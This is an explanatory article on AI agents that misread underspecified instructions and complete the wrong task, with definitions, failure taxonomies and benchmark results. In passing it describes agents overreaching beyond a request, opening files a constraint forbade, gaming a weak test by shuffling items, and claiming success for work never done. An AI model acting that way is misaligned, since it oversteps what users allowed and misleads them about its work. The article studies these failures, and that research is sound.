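# When AI agents misread a task and complete the wrong one

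## What it means to complete the wrong task

A language-model agent is a computer program that works through a task in many steps, with a language model choosing each step. The model reasons about the task in writing, calls a tool such as a file editor, a web browser or a command line, reads the result, and repeats this loop until it stops. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on how agents fail, traces the loop to a 2023 design called ReAct and finds that most agents today use it. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, supplies the tools, the prompts and the rules for when to stop.

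A trajectory is the ordered record of one run, including the agent's reasoning, its actions and what it observed after each action. For *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) collected 170 failed trajectories to study where runs go wrong. The median run with a simulated retail customer took 36 steps, and the longest of the open-ended web and file tasks took 130.

All of that work depends on an instruction, often a single sentence. The instruction is what the requester wrote, and it may not fully express the intention, which is what the requester wants done. People leave out details that seem obvious to them or that they have not thought about. An agent has only the text and the context that comes with it (files, earlier messages, standing rules), so it has to fill in the rest, and it may then do a great deal of work based on what it filled in.

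*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of developers' logged sessions with coding agents, describes a developer who was working on a web page of trending memes and asked the agent, "could we paginate?" The word covers at least two designs, page-by-page navigation, where the visitor clicks a number or a "next" button to see more items, and infinite scroll, where the page loads more items whenever the visitor nears the bottom. The agent agreed to add pagination, listed its planned changes and built infinite scroll. The list included making the page scrollable, but the agent did not present this as a choice. The developer then asked how to get to the next page, and the agent replied that the page already had "infinite scroll pagination" and needed no manual navigation. The developer was looking for a control that the agent had never set out to build,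 not reporting a crash or a bug.

### A definition

A wrong-goal completion is a run that meets three conditions:

1. The agent acts on a reading of the instruction other than the intended goal.
2. The work largely satisfies the reading that the agent adopted.
3. The run ends as if the task were finished.

An agent receives an instruction u in a context c. Together these allow a set of readings g, each specific enough to act on, and p(g | u, c) is the probability of each reading given everything an attentive reader could see. The instruction is underspecified when more than one reading has a non-negligible probability. The intended goal, g*, is the reading the requester had in mind or would endorse if shown the alternatives, and ĝ is the reading the agent adopts. S(w, g) measures how fully the finished work w satisfies a reading g. In a wrong-goal completion, ĝ ≠ g*, S(w, ĝ) is high, and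 the agent stops and hands over w as done.

Two readings of a task count as different only if some result would satisfy one and fail the other. If the developer had been happy with either design, the agent could not have chosen the wrong one.

An agent can also choose the wrong goal after reading the request carefully. Suppose an attentive reader would assign a probability of 0.6 to the requester wanting page controls and 0.4 to infinite scroll (invented figures). An agent that always builds the likelier design will still build the wrong one in four cases out of ten. In general, the chance of choosing the wrong goal is 1 − p(ĝ | u, c), which the agent can reduce only by getting more information about the requester, not by building more skillfully.

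The second condition includes the word "largely" because real work is rarely finished in every detail. The pagination case would still be the same kind of failure if the scrolling stuttered. The third condition covers both a closing message that claims success and a run that stops and leaves the requester to assume it. The closing message can be accurate about ĝ, which distinguishes this failure from false success, where the actual state of the files or the website contradicts the claim of completion.

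### Two older ideas

Statisticians had a name for this long before there were AI agents. Hypothesis testing distinguishes two kinds of error, the false alarm and the missed effect. Kimball (1957), in *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting*, added a third, "giving the right answer to the wrong problem". He deliberately excluded wrong answers to wrong problems. Similarly, an agent has completed the wrong task only if its work satisfies the reading it adopted.

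In Kimball's first example, an engineer studying corrosion brings a busy statistician a list of particle sizes. The engineer explains that his method cannot detect particles below 0.7, and asks how to estimate the mean and variance of a normal distribution from a sample cut off at that point. The statistician gives him a reprint on truncated normal distributions, and both are satisfied. The engineer comes back only because one of his computed figures falls far outside the range of a table in the reprint. It then emerges that the sizes were never a sample. The engineer had set them himself by how long he let the particles settle in a liquid, and he had measured the percentage of particles above each size, which calls for a different method. In another example, a researcher meets his statistician friend at a seminar and thanks him for some advice given over the telephone, and only the conversation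 that follows reveals that the advice answered the wrong question.

Kimball blamed these errors on poor communication by both sides, but he placed more of the responsibility on the consultant because patient questioning would have prevented most of them. Mitroff and Featheringham (1974), in *On systemic problem solving and the error of the third kind*, later defined the error as a probability, namely the chance that someone's solution addresses a different problem from the one that needed solving. In the notation above, that is roughly 1 − p(ĝ | u, c).

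Psychologists who study human error make a similar distinction. *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) defines a slip as doing something one does not intend, such as pressing the wrong key. In a mistake, people do what they meant to do, but the plan was bad. James Reason's 1990 definition, reproduced in *Human Error Types*, places mistakes in the judgements behind "the selection of an objective" or the choice of means. An agent that plans page controls but writes the code into the wrong file has made something like a slip. If it builds a sound infinite scroll for a developer who wanted page controls, it has made something like a mistake, because it chose the wrong objective.

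In a passage that the Flight Safety Foundation quotes, Reason calls mistakes "much harder to detect" than slips. He adds that they can go unnoticed for long periods and that people may dispute them even after someone finds one. Mistakes are harder to notice because the action matches the plan, whereas after a slip it doesn't.

The parallel with agents is imperfect. Reason's subjects fail to reach their own goals, whereas an agent's task comes from someone else, so an agent could check its actions against its plan flawlessly and still learn nothing about whether the goal was right. The boundary between slips and mistakes is also not entirely clear, since Norman counted errors in forming the intention as one of his three main classes of slip.

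### Failures that look similar

Several other failures can produce the same annoyed follow-up message. Small changes to the pagination request show how they differ, although more than one can occur in the same run.

Suppose the agent sets out to build page controls, and its "next" button skips every other page. The agent has the right goal but carries it out badly. Tang and colleagues have a separate category for this, and another for agents that understand the request but misjudge the software, for example by blaming a stale configuration for build errors that come from the code. Faulty execution is easier to catch than a wrong goal, because a button that skips pages fails by the standard the agent was working to.

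If the developer had written "page numbers at the bottom, no infinite scroll" and the agent had built infinite scroll anyway, it would have broken an explicit constraint. Barke and colleagues classify such runs as failures of instruction or plan adherence, and the first step in their checklist for that category is to confirm that the agent was not "solving the wrong problem". By contrast, if a developer tells an agent to leave "the interface" alone, meaning the look of the page, and the agent protects the programming interface instead, it has misread part of the task.

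Overreach is harder to separate from misreading the task. One developer in the session study asked why a slide was showing in landscape format. The agent treated the question as a complaint and changed the format, and the developer then explained that the whole presentation should be in landscape. Tang and colleagues labeled the episode as both overreach and misread intent, and both labels seem right.

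In gradual drift, the agent begins with ĝ = g* and later loses track of it. Albayaydh and colleagues describe research in which web agents had success rates of 40 to 50 percent on short versions of a task, but below 10 percent when the same task was placed in a longer interaction history, mainly because the agents lost track of the original objective and got stuck in unproductive loops. An agent that drifts works on the right goal at first, which an agent that completes the wrong task may never do.

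An agent can also exploit a scoring rule. If an automated test checks only that page two differs from page one, code that shuffles the same memes will pass, even though no developer could take "paginate" to mean that. Infinite scroll, by contrast, is something a person could reasonably have wanted.

Fabricated results fail the second condition. An agent that reports page controls it never built has a low S(w, ĝ), whatever ĝ was. Barke and colleagues describe a run in which the coordinating agent wrongly assumed that a PDF had downloaded and based its later plans on that assumption. Someone can catch an error like that by checking for the file, without knowing what the requester wanted.

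### Two hard cases

The definition assumes there is a g* for the agent to miss, but sometimes there isn't one yet. Tang and colleagues point out that developers rarely specify everything at the start, and instead refine their requests turn by turn and often change direction once they see what the agent has produced. Kimball had already listed the client whose ideas have not crystallized as one cause of his third kind of error.

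The clause about what the requester would endorse if shown the alternatives covers people who haven't considered the choice. If the meme-page developer would have picked page controls when shown both designs at the time of the request, infinite scroll was the wrong goal, even if the developer had never thought about the question before. If the developer would have accepted either design and came to dislike scrolling only after using it, the developer learned something from the result and the agent did not misread the task.

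A follow-up message can look the same whether the agent misread the goal or the requester changed their mind. Tang and colleagues say only that infinite scroll did not match the developer's "likely expectation", and the pagination case itself may be partly a change of mind. Counts of misread goals based on pushback in chat logs will therefore include some changes of mind. For some requesters, seeing the alternatives may create a preference that was not there before. In those cases, g* is better left undefined than inferred from the later preference.

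The other hard case is an agent that does what a request literally says but misses its purpose. The agent on the meme page could argue that it had paginated, since infinite scroll does fetch items in pages behind the scenes. It still completed the wrong task, because g* depends on what the requester meant, and the words are only evidence of that. Similarly, Kimball's statisticians usually gave the right answer to the question their clients had asked.

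Any purpose can serve a further purpose, though, so the definition needs a limit. Say the developer wants page controls because the page loads slowly, but enormous image files are causing the delay. The agent builds the page controls the developer had in mind, and the page stays slow. Help desk staff call it the XY problem when someone asks about an attempted solution without mentioning the underlying problem. A good colleague might well have asked why the developer wanted page controls. But g* has to be a reading that the instruction and its context support, and "could we paginate?" can't be read as "compress the images". The agent therefore completed the right task, even though adding page controls was a poor way to fix the slow page.

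Context can move that line. If the request had been "this page is too slow, could we paginate?", it would be quite plausible that the goal was speed and pagination was one suggested way to reach it. Adding page controls that left the page slow would then begin to look like a wrong-goal completion. Similarly, Kimball's engineer literally asked about truncated distributions, but Kimball still faulted the statistician, because a careful look at the numbers on the desk would have shown that they were not an ordinary sample.

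### What recent taxonomies call it

Researchers who classify agent failures have not agreed on a name for completing the wrong task, and some do not give it its own category. Albayaydh and colleagues sorted more than sixty published error categories into six clusters, from faulty tool calls to measurement problems, and none is devoted to misread goals.

*AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) has a category called "goal misinterpretation" for when an agent "works on the wrong problem or misreads a constraint". It also classifies the decisions an agent faces, including whether to ask. Its example is a user who says "reschedule the meeting" when two meetings match, where the typical failure is "Acting on an arbitrary interpretation". The paper presents its nine failure categories as those of AgentRx with slightly updated terminology, but the lists differ in more than wording. AgentAtlas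 has categories for looping and contaminated memory that AgentRx lacks, and AgentRx has no category called goal misinterpretation.

The closest AgentRx label is Intent–Plan Misalignment, which Barke and colleagues define as misinterpreting the user's goal or constraints and so producing an incorrect plan. They use the label more loosely than this. At one point they describe it as forming "the wrong plan from the correct intent", which would be a different error. In one web-research run, the annotators repeatedly applied it to a coordinating agent that kept trying to get information by email, because they considered email a poor strategy, which in Reason's terms is a fault in the means.

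AgentRx also divides wrong-goal completion by cause. It labels a run Intent–Plan Misalignment if the agent misunderstood information it had, and Under-specified User Intent if the agent went ahead without a detail that nobody had supplied. The pagination case fits the second label at least as well as the first. By the published percentages, about 13 of the 170 failed runs carry the first label and about 21 the second. Because the collection contains only failures, these figures don't show how often agents in general fail in either way. Neither label requires the agent to have finished its work and presented it as done. The closest match to the definition above is Tang and colleagues' category Misread Developer Intent, which they describe as a plausible way of making an underspecified request concrete.

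People can apply the AgentRx labels fairly consistently. Three annotators reached a mean kappa of 0.89 on 30 trajectories, where 1 is perfect agreement. Automated judges have more trouble with the Intent–Plan and Under-specified User Intent categories. Barke and colleagues gave GPT-5 the retail trajectories and a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each category, and it labelled 5.6 percent of the Intent–Plan cases correctly. With a log of the constraints each run had violated, it labelled 61.1 percent correctly. These percentages are rough because the retail set contains only six such cases, with three attempts at each. The model labelled none of the set's 13 Under-specified User Intent cases correctly, with or without the log.

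## Kinds of ambiguity in instructions to agents

An instruction can have more than one reading because the requester left something out, used words with more than one meaning, made conflicting demands, or assumed something that isn't true. Any of these problems can affect the goal (the result the requester wants), a constraint (a limit on what the agent may do), the input or object being worked on, or the context, such as the conventions of the team that will use the result. Knowing how a problem arose and what it affects makes it easier to work out what would resolve it.

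Researchers use similar schemes. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), a study of robots that answer questions about their surroundings, has separate categories for descriptions that fit several objects, information the robot can't observe and questions with a false premise. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts gaps by whether information is ambiguous or missing, and by whether it concerns the goal, the context or a constraint. It counts inputs as part of the context and leaves out conflicts and false assumptions. Its scheme draws partly on LHAW, another 2026 benchmark, in which researchers remove information from long tasks.

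These kinds of ambiguity overlap. The developer who asked "could we paginate?" used a word that covers two designs, but one could equally say the developer left out a detail.

### Missing information

One AM-Bench task is to pick out a company's bank transactions. In one run, the instruction left out some details, and GPT-5.6 Sol asked which company to look for and where to save the output. If the data covered both a parent company and its subsidiary, an agent that guessed the parent would produce a different list from one that guessed the subsidiary, and both lists could be free of errors.

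Agents sometimes go ahead with a task even when the instruction is missing a parameter. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents refrain from acting when they should, describes two cases in which Gemini 3 Flash did this. At one point it chose 2020 without mentioning that it had a choice. One of the two instructions was ungrammatical, which was a sign that something was missing.

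Local conventions are harder to notice, because the requester may not think to mention them. Suppose a developer asks an agent to "add a price column to the orders table". The agent could store a price as the decimal 19.99 or as the whole number 1999, and this team uses whole numbers because it records all money in cents. If the agent picks decimals, its column will work in isolation but give wrong totals once other code adds it to the existing ones. The agent could find this convention by looking at the neighboring columns, but it could not find one that only the team members know, such as never changing the database on a Friday.

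### Ambiguous wording

A user who types "Go back to the old config" knows which config they mean, but the agent could find two, a file called config.old in the project folder and the settings in the version history from before last week's edit. The agent could copy the file over the current settings or reverse the edit. If the file is a year old, copying it would also wipe out a year of other changes.

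Here the ambiguity comes from what is in the folder as much as from the words. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* with requests such as "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva". They varied how many records matched the description and how much the search tool revealed about the matches. With a single match, 36 agents took the requested action in 80 percent of runs on average. With two matches, both listed, that fell to 20 percent. When the search showed one record but reported a total of two, the agents still acted in 54 percent of runs. When it returned the first match with no hint of another, they acted in 79 percent, about the same as when only one match existed.

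Agents aren't to blame for all of that last figure. Zhao and colleagues prove that if nothing an agent can look up differs between the two situations, it will act without asking equally often in both. Newer models make better use of the hints they get. When the search count included the second record, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra always opened it and then never acted. With no hint, they acted at least 93 percent of the time. In a separate test, the researchers added a second customer with the same name and zip code to an existing retail benchmark. When the lookup returned that customer first, the earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations.

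A reference can also be ambiguous when the agent can see all the candidates. *EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that shop, save tutorials and bookmark places on simulated websites while receiving video from the user's point of view, as they might from smart glasses. In one task, the user wants the candy right next to a blue Airheads bag, but Trolli is on its left and Russell Stover on its right. GPT-6.1 Terra asked which one the user meant, learned it was the left one, and added Trolli to the cart. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash added Trolli without asking. All four runs passed because the scoring program checks only the final state of the website.

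The benchmark's main set has 28 tasks with unclear references like this one. The same four models succeeded in 78 of their 112 runs. Chen and colleagues reviewed those successes and found that in 69 of them, the agent had chosen an item while at least two plausible objects still called for different choices. Of the other nine, a reply from the user had resolved the ambiguity in three, other evidence had resolved it in three, and three were unclear. The agents may well have been picking the likelier object rather than choosing at random, but the success rate is a poor guide to whether they knew what the user meant.

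DeepSeek completed all 28 tasks when the researchers described the intended item in text, compared with 14 when it had to work from the video and the original request. Some of that difference comes from the difficulty of interpreting video, but the result suggests that using the website was not the main obstacle.

A constraint can be unclear about its scope, meaning which rows, users or files it covers. An agent told "don't email people who have unsubscribed" could remove those people from the newsletter list, or it could block every message to them, including receipts and password resets. Some customers would then be unable to get back into their accounts. The scope of a goal can also be unclear, as in "delete the test accounts" when some accounts with "test" in their names belong to real customers.

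Verbs can also be ambiguous. "Finalize the contract" could mean saving the last draft or sending it out for signature. *AgentAbstain* includes five cases with such verbs, including "finalize", and no model pointed out the ambiguity to the user in any of them. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, gives the example of an agent that assumes "clean up" means dropna, a command that deletes incomplete entries from a table. If the user wanted consistent spelling and date formats, the command would delete data without fixing either.

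When an instruction sets a vague standard of quality, the agent may know what kind of improvement is wanted but not how to measure it. "Make it faster" could mean that each page should appear sooner, or that the server should handle more visitors at once. An agent might store ready-made copies of popular pages for the first, and process requests in batches for the second. Batching can make each visitor wait longer, so an agent could improve one measure while making the other worse. Even when the measure is clear, the requester hasn't said how fast is fast enough, so the agent has to decide when to stop.

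### Conflicting and outdated requirements

Sometimes each part of an instruction is clear, but the parts conflict. For example, a project's standing rules forbid changes to functions that outside programs use, and a developer asks the agent to rename one of those functions everywhere. If the agent takes the request to override the rule, it renames the function, and outside programs that call the old name stop working. If it assumes the rule still applies, it adds the new name and keeps the old one as an alias. More information about the code won't settle which reading is right, because that depends on which instruction the requester would give up.

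In a conversation, a later message often replaces an earlier one, but people rarely say how much of the earlier request still applies. In one EgoUseBench task, the user asks for a tutorial on repainting and later wants one that also covers preparing the surface. Terra had already saved a guide when the follow-up arrived. It found and saved a suitable new guide, then stopped with eight steps left and both guides in the playlist. The scoring program failed the run because it accepted only a playlist with one suitable guide.

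Chen and colleagues tested the same 98 tasks with a follow-up sent either while the agent was still working or after it had finished. DeepSeek succeeded on 73.5 percent of tasks when the follow-up came early and 53.1 percent when it came late. On 26 tasks it succeeded only with the early follow-up. In 20 of those, it also found a complete new answer in the late version but left extra items on the website. Terra and Kimi K2.6 also did worse with late follow-ups. Agents had fewer steps left in the late version, which could account for part of the drop, but leftover selections were still common.

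How much these leftovers matter depends on the task. The benchmark counts both an extra item in a shopping cart and an extra video in a playlist as failures, but the extra item costs the user money, while the extra video is a minor nuisance. Someone could also reasonably read the follow-up on repainting as a request for a second tutorial.

An agent's choice can also become outdated without a new message from the user. A user may ask for "the tortillas I'm using" when the camera shows only part of the package, and a later view may show that the agent put the wrong product in the cart. The main set has 15 tasks in which new video invalidates an earlier choice. Doubao completed 13 of them (86.7 percent) when it had the whole recording in advance, but only 8 (53.3 percent) when the video arrived as it worked.

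### False assumptions

A user writes, "Delete the folder 'Q3 Drafts'. It is empty," but the folder contains one file. The agent should delete the folder and its file if the remark about emptiness was a passing comment, but if the remark was the reason deletion seemed safe, the agent should leave the folder alone and report the file.

Zhao and colleagues also ran tasks of this kind. The 27 agents that reliably acted when a record was empty, as the user claimed, went ahead in an average of 28 percent of runs when the record's item count contradicted that claim, and in 67 percent when the request didn't mention emptiness. The false claim made agents more careful, apparently because it gave them something to check. The effect reversed when the user falsely claimed that "there is only one" matching reservation. Eighteen agents that reliably acted on a single record went ahead in 78 percent of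 runs with the claim and 65 percent without it, even though the search count was two.

Other false assumptions concern the method. In the XY problem, for example, a user asks for help with an attempted solution, believing that it will work. No database record can refute that belief. *XYBench* (Yerukola, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) contains 8,115 questions with this structure, most of them synthetic. In one, a baker whose frosting keeps sliding off the cupcakes asks what to add to thicken it. The literal answer is cornstarch, but the cupcakes are still warm, and the baker should let them cool.

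The models in the study scored between 0.75 and 0.92 for addressing the literal request, but between 0.33 and 0.71 for addressing the underlying one. On questions from technical forums, the models identified the misconception at most 63 percent of the time, compared with 79 to 90 percent for human answers. This comparison favors the human answers because Yerukola and colleagues found the questions by searching for threads in which someone had already mentioned an XY problem.

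The study tests single replies, which can offer the cornstarch and then suggest letting the cupcakes cool. An agent usually has to choose one interpretation. If asked to write a regular expression (a text-matching pattern) that extracts prices from an XML file, it could write a pattern that breaks when the file's structure changes, or a short program that uses an XML parser. The parser is better if the requester only wants the prices, but useless if the pattern has to go into software that accepts only regular expressions. As with the slow meme page, writing the pattern counts as completing the wrong task only if the context shows that the requester cared more about the purpose than the method.

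### Consequential and harmless ambiguity

Most instructions leave many points open, most of which don't matter. If a user asks for a script to rename some photos, the agent has to choose variable names, and any sensible ones will do. Under the definition in the previous section, different choices of variable names don't count as different readings of the instruction.

Chen and colleagues needed to tell such cases apart when they built their tasks, because a task that agents can solve without the missing clue doesn't test whether they find it. Let H be the set of plausible readings, and for each reading h let G_h be the set of acceptable results. The researchers checked whether the information left in the task pointed to a result that belongs to every G_h. Such a result satisfies the requester whichever reading they intended.

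The same check works for ambiguity in general. If the sets are identical, the ambiguity is harmless. If they share only some results, the agent can avoid the problem by choosing a shared one. For example, a user who asks for a copy of a report "in the shared folder", when there are two, will probably be happy to find it in both. If the sets have nothing in common, the ambiguity is consequential. Buying both candies doesn't help a user who wanted one, because they would have to pay for the other.

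Whether an ambiguity is harmless depends on the context. The name of an output file doesn't matter to a person who opens it by hand, but it does matter if another program expects an exact name. A good outcome doesn't show that an ambiguity was harmless. *AgentAbstain* calls it "safety-by-luck" when a model overlooks the ambiguity and happens to choose the less risky reading. The three agents that put Trolli in the cart without asking got the correct result, but the same choice would have been wrong for a user who meant the candy on the right.

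### What different gaps cost

AM-Bench compares kinds of gap most directly, because it keeps the task the same and changes only the information in the instructions. Huang and colleagues adapted 48 tasks from earlier benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harness-Bench. Each task has a complete version and six incomplete ones, in which information about the goal, the context or the constraints is ambiguous or missing. GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the incomplete versions and the researchers reviewed them.

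In one complete task, the agent must count the lines in a file and submit the number. In the ambiguous-goal version, it must submit "a suitable summary" of the file, which could also mean a paragraph about its contents. The missing-goal version names the file and lists what the agent must not access, but doesn't give the agent anything to do. In a sales-report task, the ambiguous-context version doesn't identify the authoritative data source, and the missing-context version also omits how to submit the report. In a scheduling task, the complete version forbids access to certain protected profiles and validation files. The ambiguous version forbids access only to "clearly" secret material, while a tool description presents a validation file as part of the submission, and the missing version leaves out the ban entirely.

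The researchers ran five models (DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, and GLM-5.3) in each of four harnesses (Codex, NanoBot, NullClaw and OpenClaw). Each combination attempted every version three times, for a total of 20,160 runs, each limited to 300 seconds. They scored every run against the complete version of the task, including requirements the agent never saw. A run succeeded only if it completed the work and kept to the constraints. The table gives the averages. Tokens are the units of text that models process, and they largely determine what a run costs.

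| Version of the task | Completed (%) | Kept constraints (%) | Both (%) | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | 106,900 |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 126,700 |
| Missing goal | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 119,500 |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 181,100 |
| Missing context | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 166,000 |
| Ambiguous constraint | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 125,900 |
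| Missing constraint | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 138,100 |

Gaps in the goal reduced completion the most, by 57 percentage points on average. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so agents that sensibly stopped to ask counted as not finishing, along with those that completed the wrong goal. For Codex with GLM-5.3, which the researchers examined more closely, 112 of 141 runs with a missing goal kept to the constraints without completing the task. The agent asked for clarification in 55 of those 112. Signs of misreading were clearer when the goal was ambiguous. On the tasks with full records, Codex with GLM-5.3 used a tool meant for some other goal in 72.8 percent of runs, compared with 4.9 percent when the instructions were complete.

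Gaps in the context increased token use the most, by about 67,000 tokens per run. Huang and colleagues think agents may have used these tokens to find and compare possible data sources. Despite the extra work, success fell by nearly two-thirds when the context was ambiguous and by about three-quarters when it was missing.

Gaps in the constraints barely affected completion, but compliance fell by 73 points on average. When the constraint was missing, 77.5 percent of all runs finished the job in a way the requester had meant to rule out. These runs look most like wrong-goal completions. The figure probably exaggerates the effect of forgetting to mention a rule, because the scheduling task without the ban also told the agent to use any validation material "that appears useful". An agent that opened the protected file was arguably following instructions. The ambiguous version is a fairer test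 because it kept some of the prohibition, and 38.6 percent of its runs finished the work and broke a constraint.

Incomplete instructions also made results less repeatable. With complete instructions, 85.0 percent of the combinations of task, model and harness succeeded at least once in three attempts, and 67.0 percent succeeded all three times. With an ambiguous goal, the figures were 39.7 and 10.8 percent. A single successful run is therefore weak evidence that an agent will read the same instruction correctly next time.

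GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna had the highest success rates on tasks with full information, but ranked fourth and fifth by average success rate across the six incomplete versions. Switching the harness from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's average success on the incomplete tasks by 8.6 points but lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1.

### Estimated gains from clarification

Since nobody replied to the agents, Huang and colleagues had to estimate what their questions might have been worth. They took each run in which the agent asked for clarification and replaced its result with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of that task. All other runs kept their actual results. If C is 1 for a run with a question and 0 otherwise, J is the run's actual success and F is the average success on the complete version, then the estimated success is:

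J_clar = (1 − C)J + CF

For example, suppose an agent asks a question and fails the task, but succeeds in two of its three runs with complete instructions. The failed run then counts as two-thirds of a success. If the agent had failed without asking, the run would still count as zero. The researchers replaced scores this way for both completion and compliance.

Estimated completion rose by 15.4 percentage points on average for gaps in the goal and by 8.0 points for gaps in the context. Most of the rise for goals came from missing goals, where completion rose by 24.2 points, compared with 6.6 points for ambiguous goals. Agents asked in 31.8 percent of runs when the goal was missing and in 13.2 percent when it was ambiguous, perhaps because a missing goal is hard to overlook, while an ambiguous one still gives the agent something to do.

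When a constraint was missing, letting agents ask questions raised completion by only 1.2 points, where there was little to recover, and compliance by 4.5 points, leaving it at about 30 percent. Questions about constraints can help, but agents asked in just 4.9 percent of these runs. When they did ask, restoring the constraint raised success from zero to 64.8 percent, which comes to about 3 points across all runs (0.049 × 64.8). An instruction looks complete even when a prohibition is left out, so the agent has little reason to ask.

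The estimates assume that the user's answer would supply everything missing and that the agent would then perform as if it had known it from the start. A question counts in full even if it was about something else, and the estimates don't account for the burden of the exchange or any rule the agent broke before asking. They also cover only the questions that agents actually asked, so they don't show what an agent that asked more often could achieve. The harness may affect how often agents ask. In the NullClaw harness, they asked in 26.6 percent of runs on the incomplete tasks, compared with 8.5 to 10.7 percent in the other three harnesses. NullClaw's actual success rate was 2.3 points below that of Codex, but its estimated rate was 6.4 points higher.

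## How an agent settles on one reading without saying so

An agent given an underspecified instruction can ask what the requester meant, state an assumption and keep working, or keep working without mentioning that there was a choice. The agent on the meme page could have asked, "Do you want numbered pages or infinite scroll?" It could have stated its assumption, "I'll assume infinite scroll, so tell me if you'd prefer page numbers." Or it could have written "I'll add pagination" and started on the code. Stating the assumption lets the developer object, although the agent doesn't wait for a reply.

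In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) call these responses Ask, Assume and Unaware. They studied deep research agents, which run many searches and then write a long report with citations. GPT-5.4 mini labeled each response based on the query, the agent's recorded reasoning and its answer, using Unaware when it found no sign that the agent had recognized a gap. Its labels closely matched the researchers' labels on a sample of 192 responses (kappa = 0.92).

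The label is consistent, but a transcript can't establish that the model was "unaware". Let a be the share of runs in which the model registers the ambiguity, and let s be the share of those runs in which it writes nothing about it. The share of silent runs is then 1 − a + as. If 90 percent of runs are silent, the model may have registered the ambiguity in 10 percent of runs and mentioned it every time (a = 0.1, s = 0), or registered it in every run and written nothing about it in 90 percent of them (a = 1, s = 0.9). More transcripts of the same kind won't distinguish these cases.

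Written reasoning helps, but some models return very little of it. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave several models a task description that made no sense. When the models acted anyway, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acknowledged the problem more than 90 percent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol less than 3 percent. The gap may partly reflect how much each model wrote, since DeepSeek returned a median of 3,056 characters of analysis per response and GPT-5.6 Sol returned 106.

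Sometimes an agent's choice between readings is noticeable only when a second agent chooses differently. In *Agentic AI for Gravitational Wave Data Analysis* (2026), two coding agents received an instruction containing "SNR in [7,50]", a range of signal-to-noise ratios, and neither flagged the ambiguity. Claude Code raised the lower limit to 8, the threshold for detecting a signal. Codex used the whole range and recorded one missed detection at 7.97.

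### How a guess becomes part of the task

For the pagination session, Tang and colleagues report the agent's plan and the result. The other steps below are a plausible reconstruction of how such a run could go.

The agent begins by restating the task in its reasoning as "The user wants more memes to load as they browse." This narrows the request, though it reads like a paraphrase. "Paginate" could mean numbered pages or infinite scroll, and the restatement fits infinite scroll better. At every later step, the agent reads both the user's request and its own restatement, which is the more specific of the two.

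Next, the agent searches the project for code that responds to scrolling. It finds a function that fetches the next batch of memes. The function would suit both infinite scroll and page controls, but the agent isn't comparing the designs. If another part of the site already has numbered pages, a search for scrolling code may miss them. The results seem to support the agent's reading, although that reading determined what it searched for.

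The agent then writes a plan to make the page scrollable, detect when the visitor nears the bottom, fetch more memes and show a loading symbol. Every item is about how to build infinite scroll. A reviewer could catch a missing step in the plan, but would have to check separately whether the developer wanted infinite scroll at all.

In a larger project, the agent might hand the work to a subagent, a second agent that starts with only the context it receives. The main agent writes in the handover note, "Add infinite scroll to the meme page, 20 items at a time." The original request had two possible readings, but the note has only one, so even a subagent that asks about every unclear point has no reason to ask about the design. When the subagent reports that infinite scroll works, the main agent has one more message that presents the design as settled.

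Liu and colleagues recorded Qwen3.5-Plus making this kind of inference on a shopping page for curtains. The task description was unreadable, and the history showed that the previous action had been to select grey. The model noted that nobody had stated the goal, then reasoned, "assuming 'grey' was the intended constraint (otherwise why click it?)", and bought the curtains. The click was some evidence of what the shopper wanted, because the researchers had taken the history from a run in which the task was visible. If the click had been a guess, the model would have been using the guess as evidence that the guess was right.

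An agent may also restate the task correctly and then not follow it. In another of their examples, a model trained on demonstrations that began with a restatement wrote "put two cellphone in safe" and then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

### Deep research with details missing

Wen and colleagues based their vague queries on what people leave out in practice. Three junior researchers used a deep research agent for two weeks and rewrote any query that produced an unsatisfactory answer. In 176 cases, the final query contained information that the original lacked. Of those originals, 45 percent lacked a limit on scope (such as a period, place or population), 37 percent lacked a precise technical term, and 33 percent lacked a preference about the answer, with some lacking more than one.

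The researchers removed the same kinds of information from queries in three existing benchmarks, either one kind at a time or all together. They gave the complete and vague versions to two agents trained for deep research, DR Tulu and Tongyi-DR, and to GPT-5.4 with DR Tulu's tools. The system prompt contained no warning that a query might be incomplete. An automated judge scored every answer against the needs expressed in the complete query. The table shows how the agents responded when all the applicable details were missing, along with the average scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

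| Benchmark | Agent | Ask (%) | Assume (%) | Unaware (%) | Score, complete query | Score, vague query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | DR Tulu | 0.2 | 12.6 | 87.2 | 0.791 | 0.294 |
| ResearchQA | GPT-5.4 with tools | 18.1 | 7.6 | 74.3 | 0.610 | 0.215 |
| ResearchQA | Tongyi-DR | 1.2 | 6.0 | 92.8 | 0.840 | 0.334 |
| ScholarQA-Bench | DR Tulu | 1.0 | 12.9 | 86.1 | 0.477 | 0.308 |
| ScholarQA-Bench | GPT-5.4 with tools | 12.9 | 13.9 | 73.1 | 0.524 | 0.377 |
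| ScholarQA-Bench | Tongyi-DR | 0.5 | 15.5 | 84.0 | 0.438 | 0.207 |
| DeepResearch Bench | DR Tulu | 1.0 | 51.0 | 48.0 | 0.457 | 0.258 |
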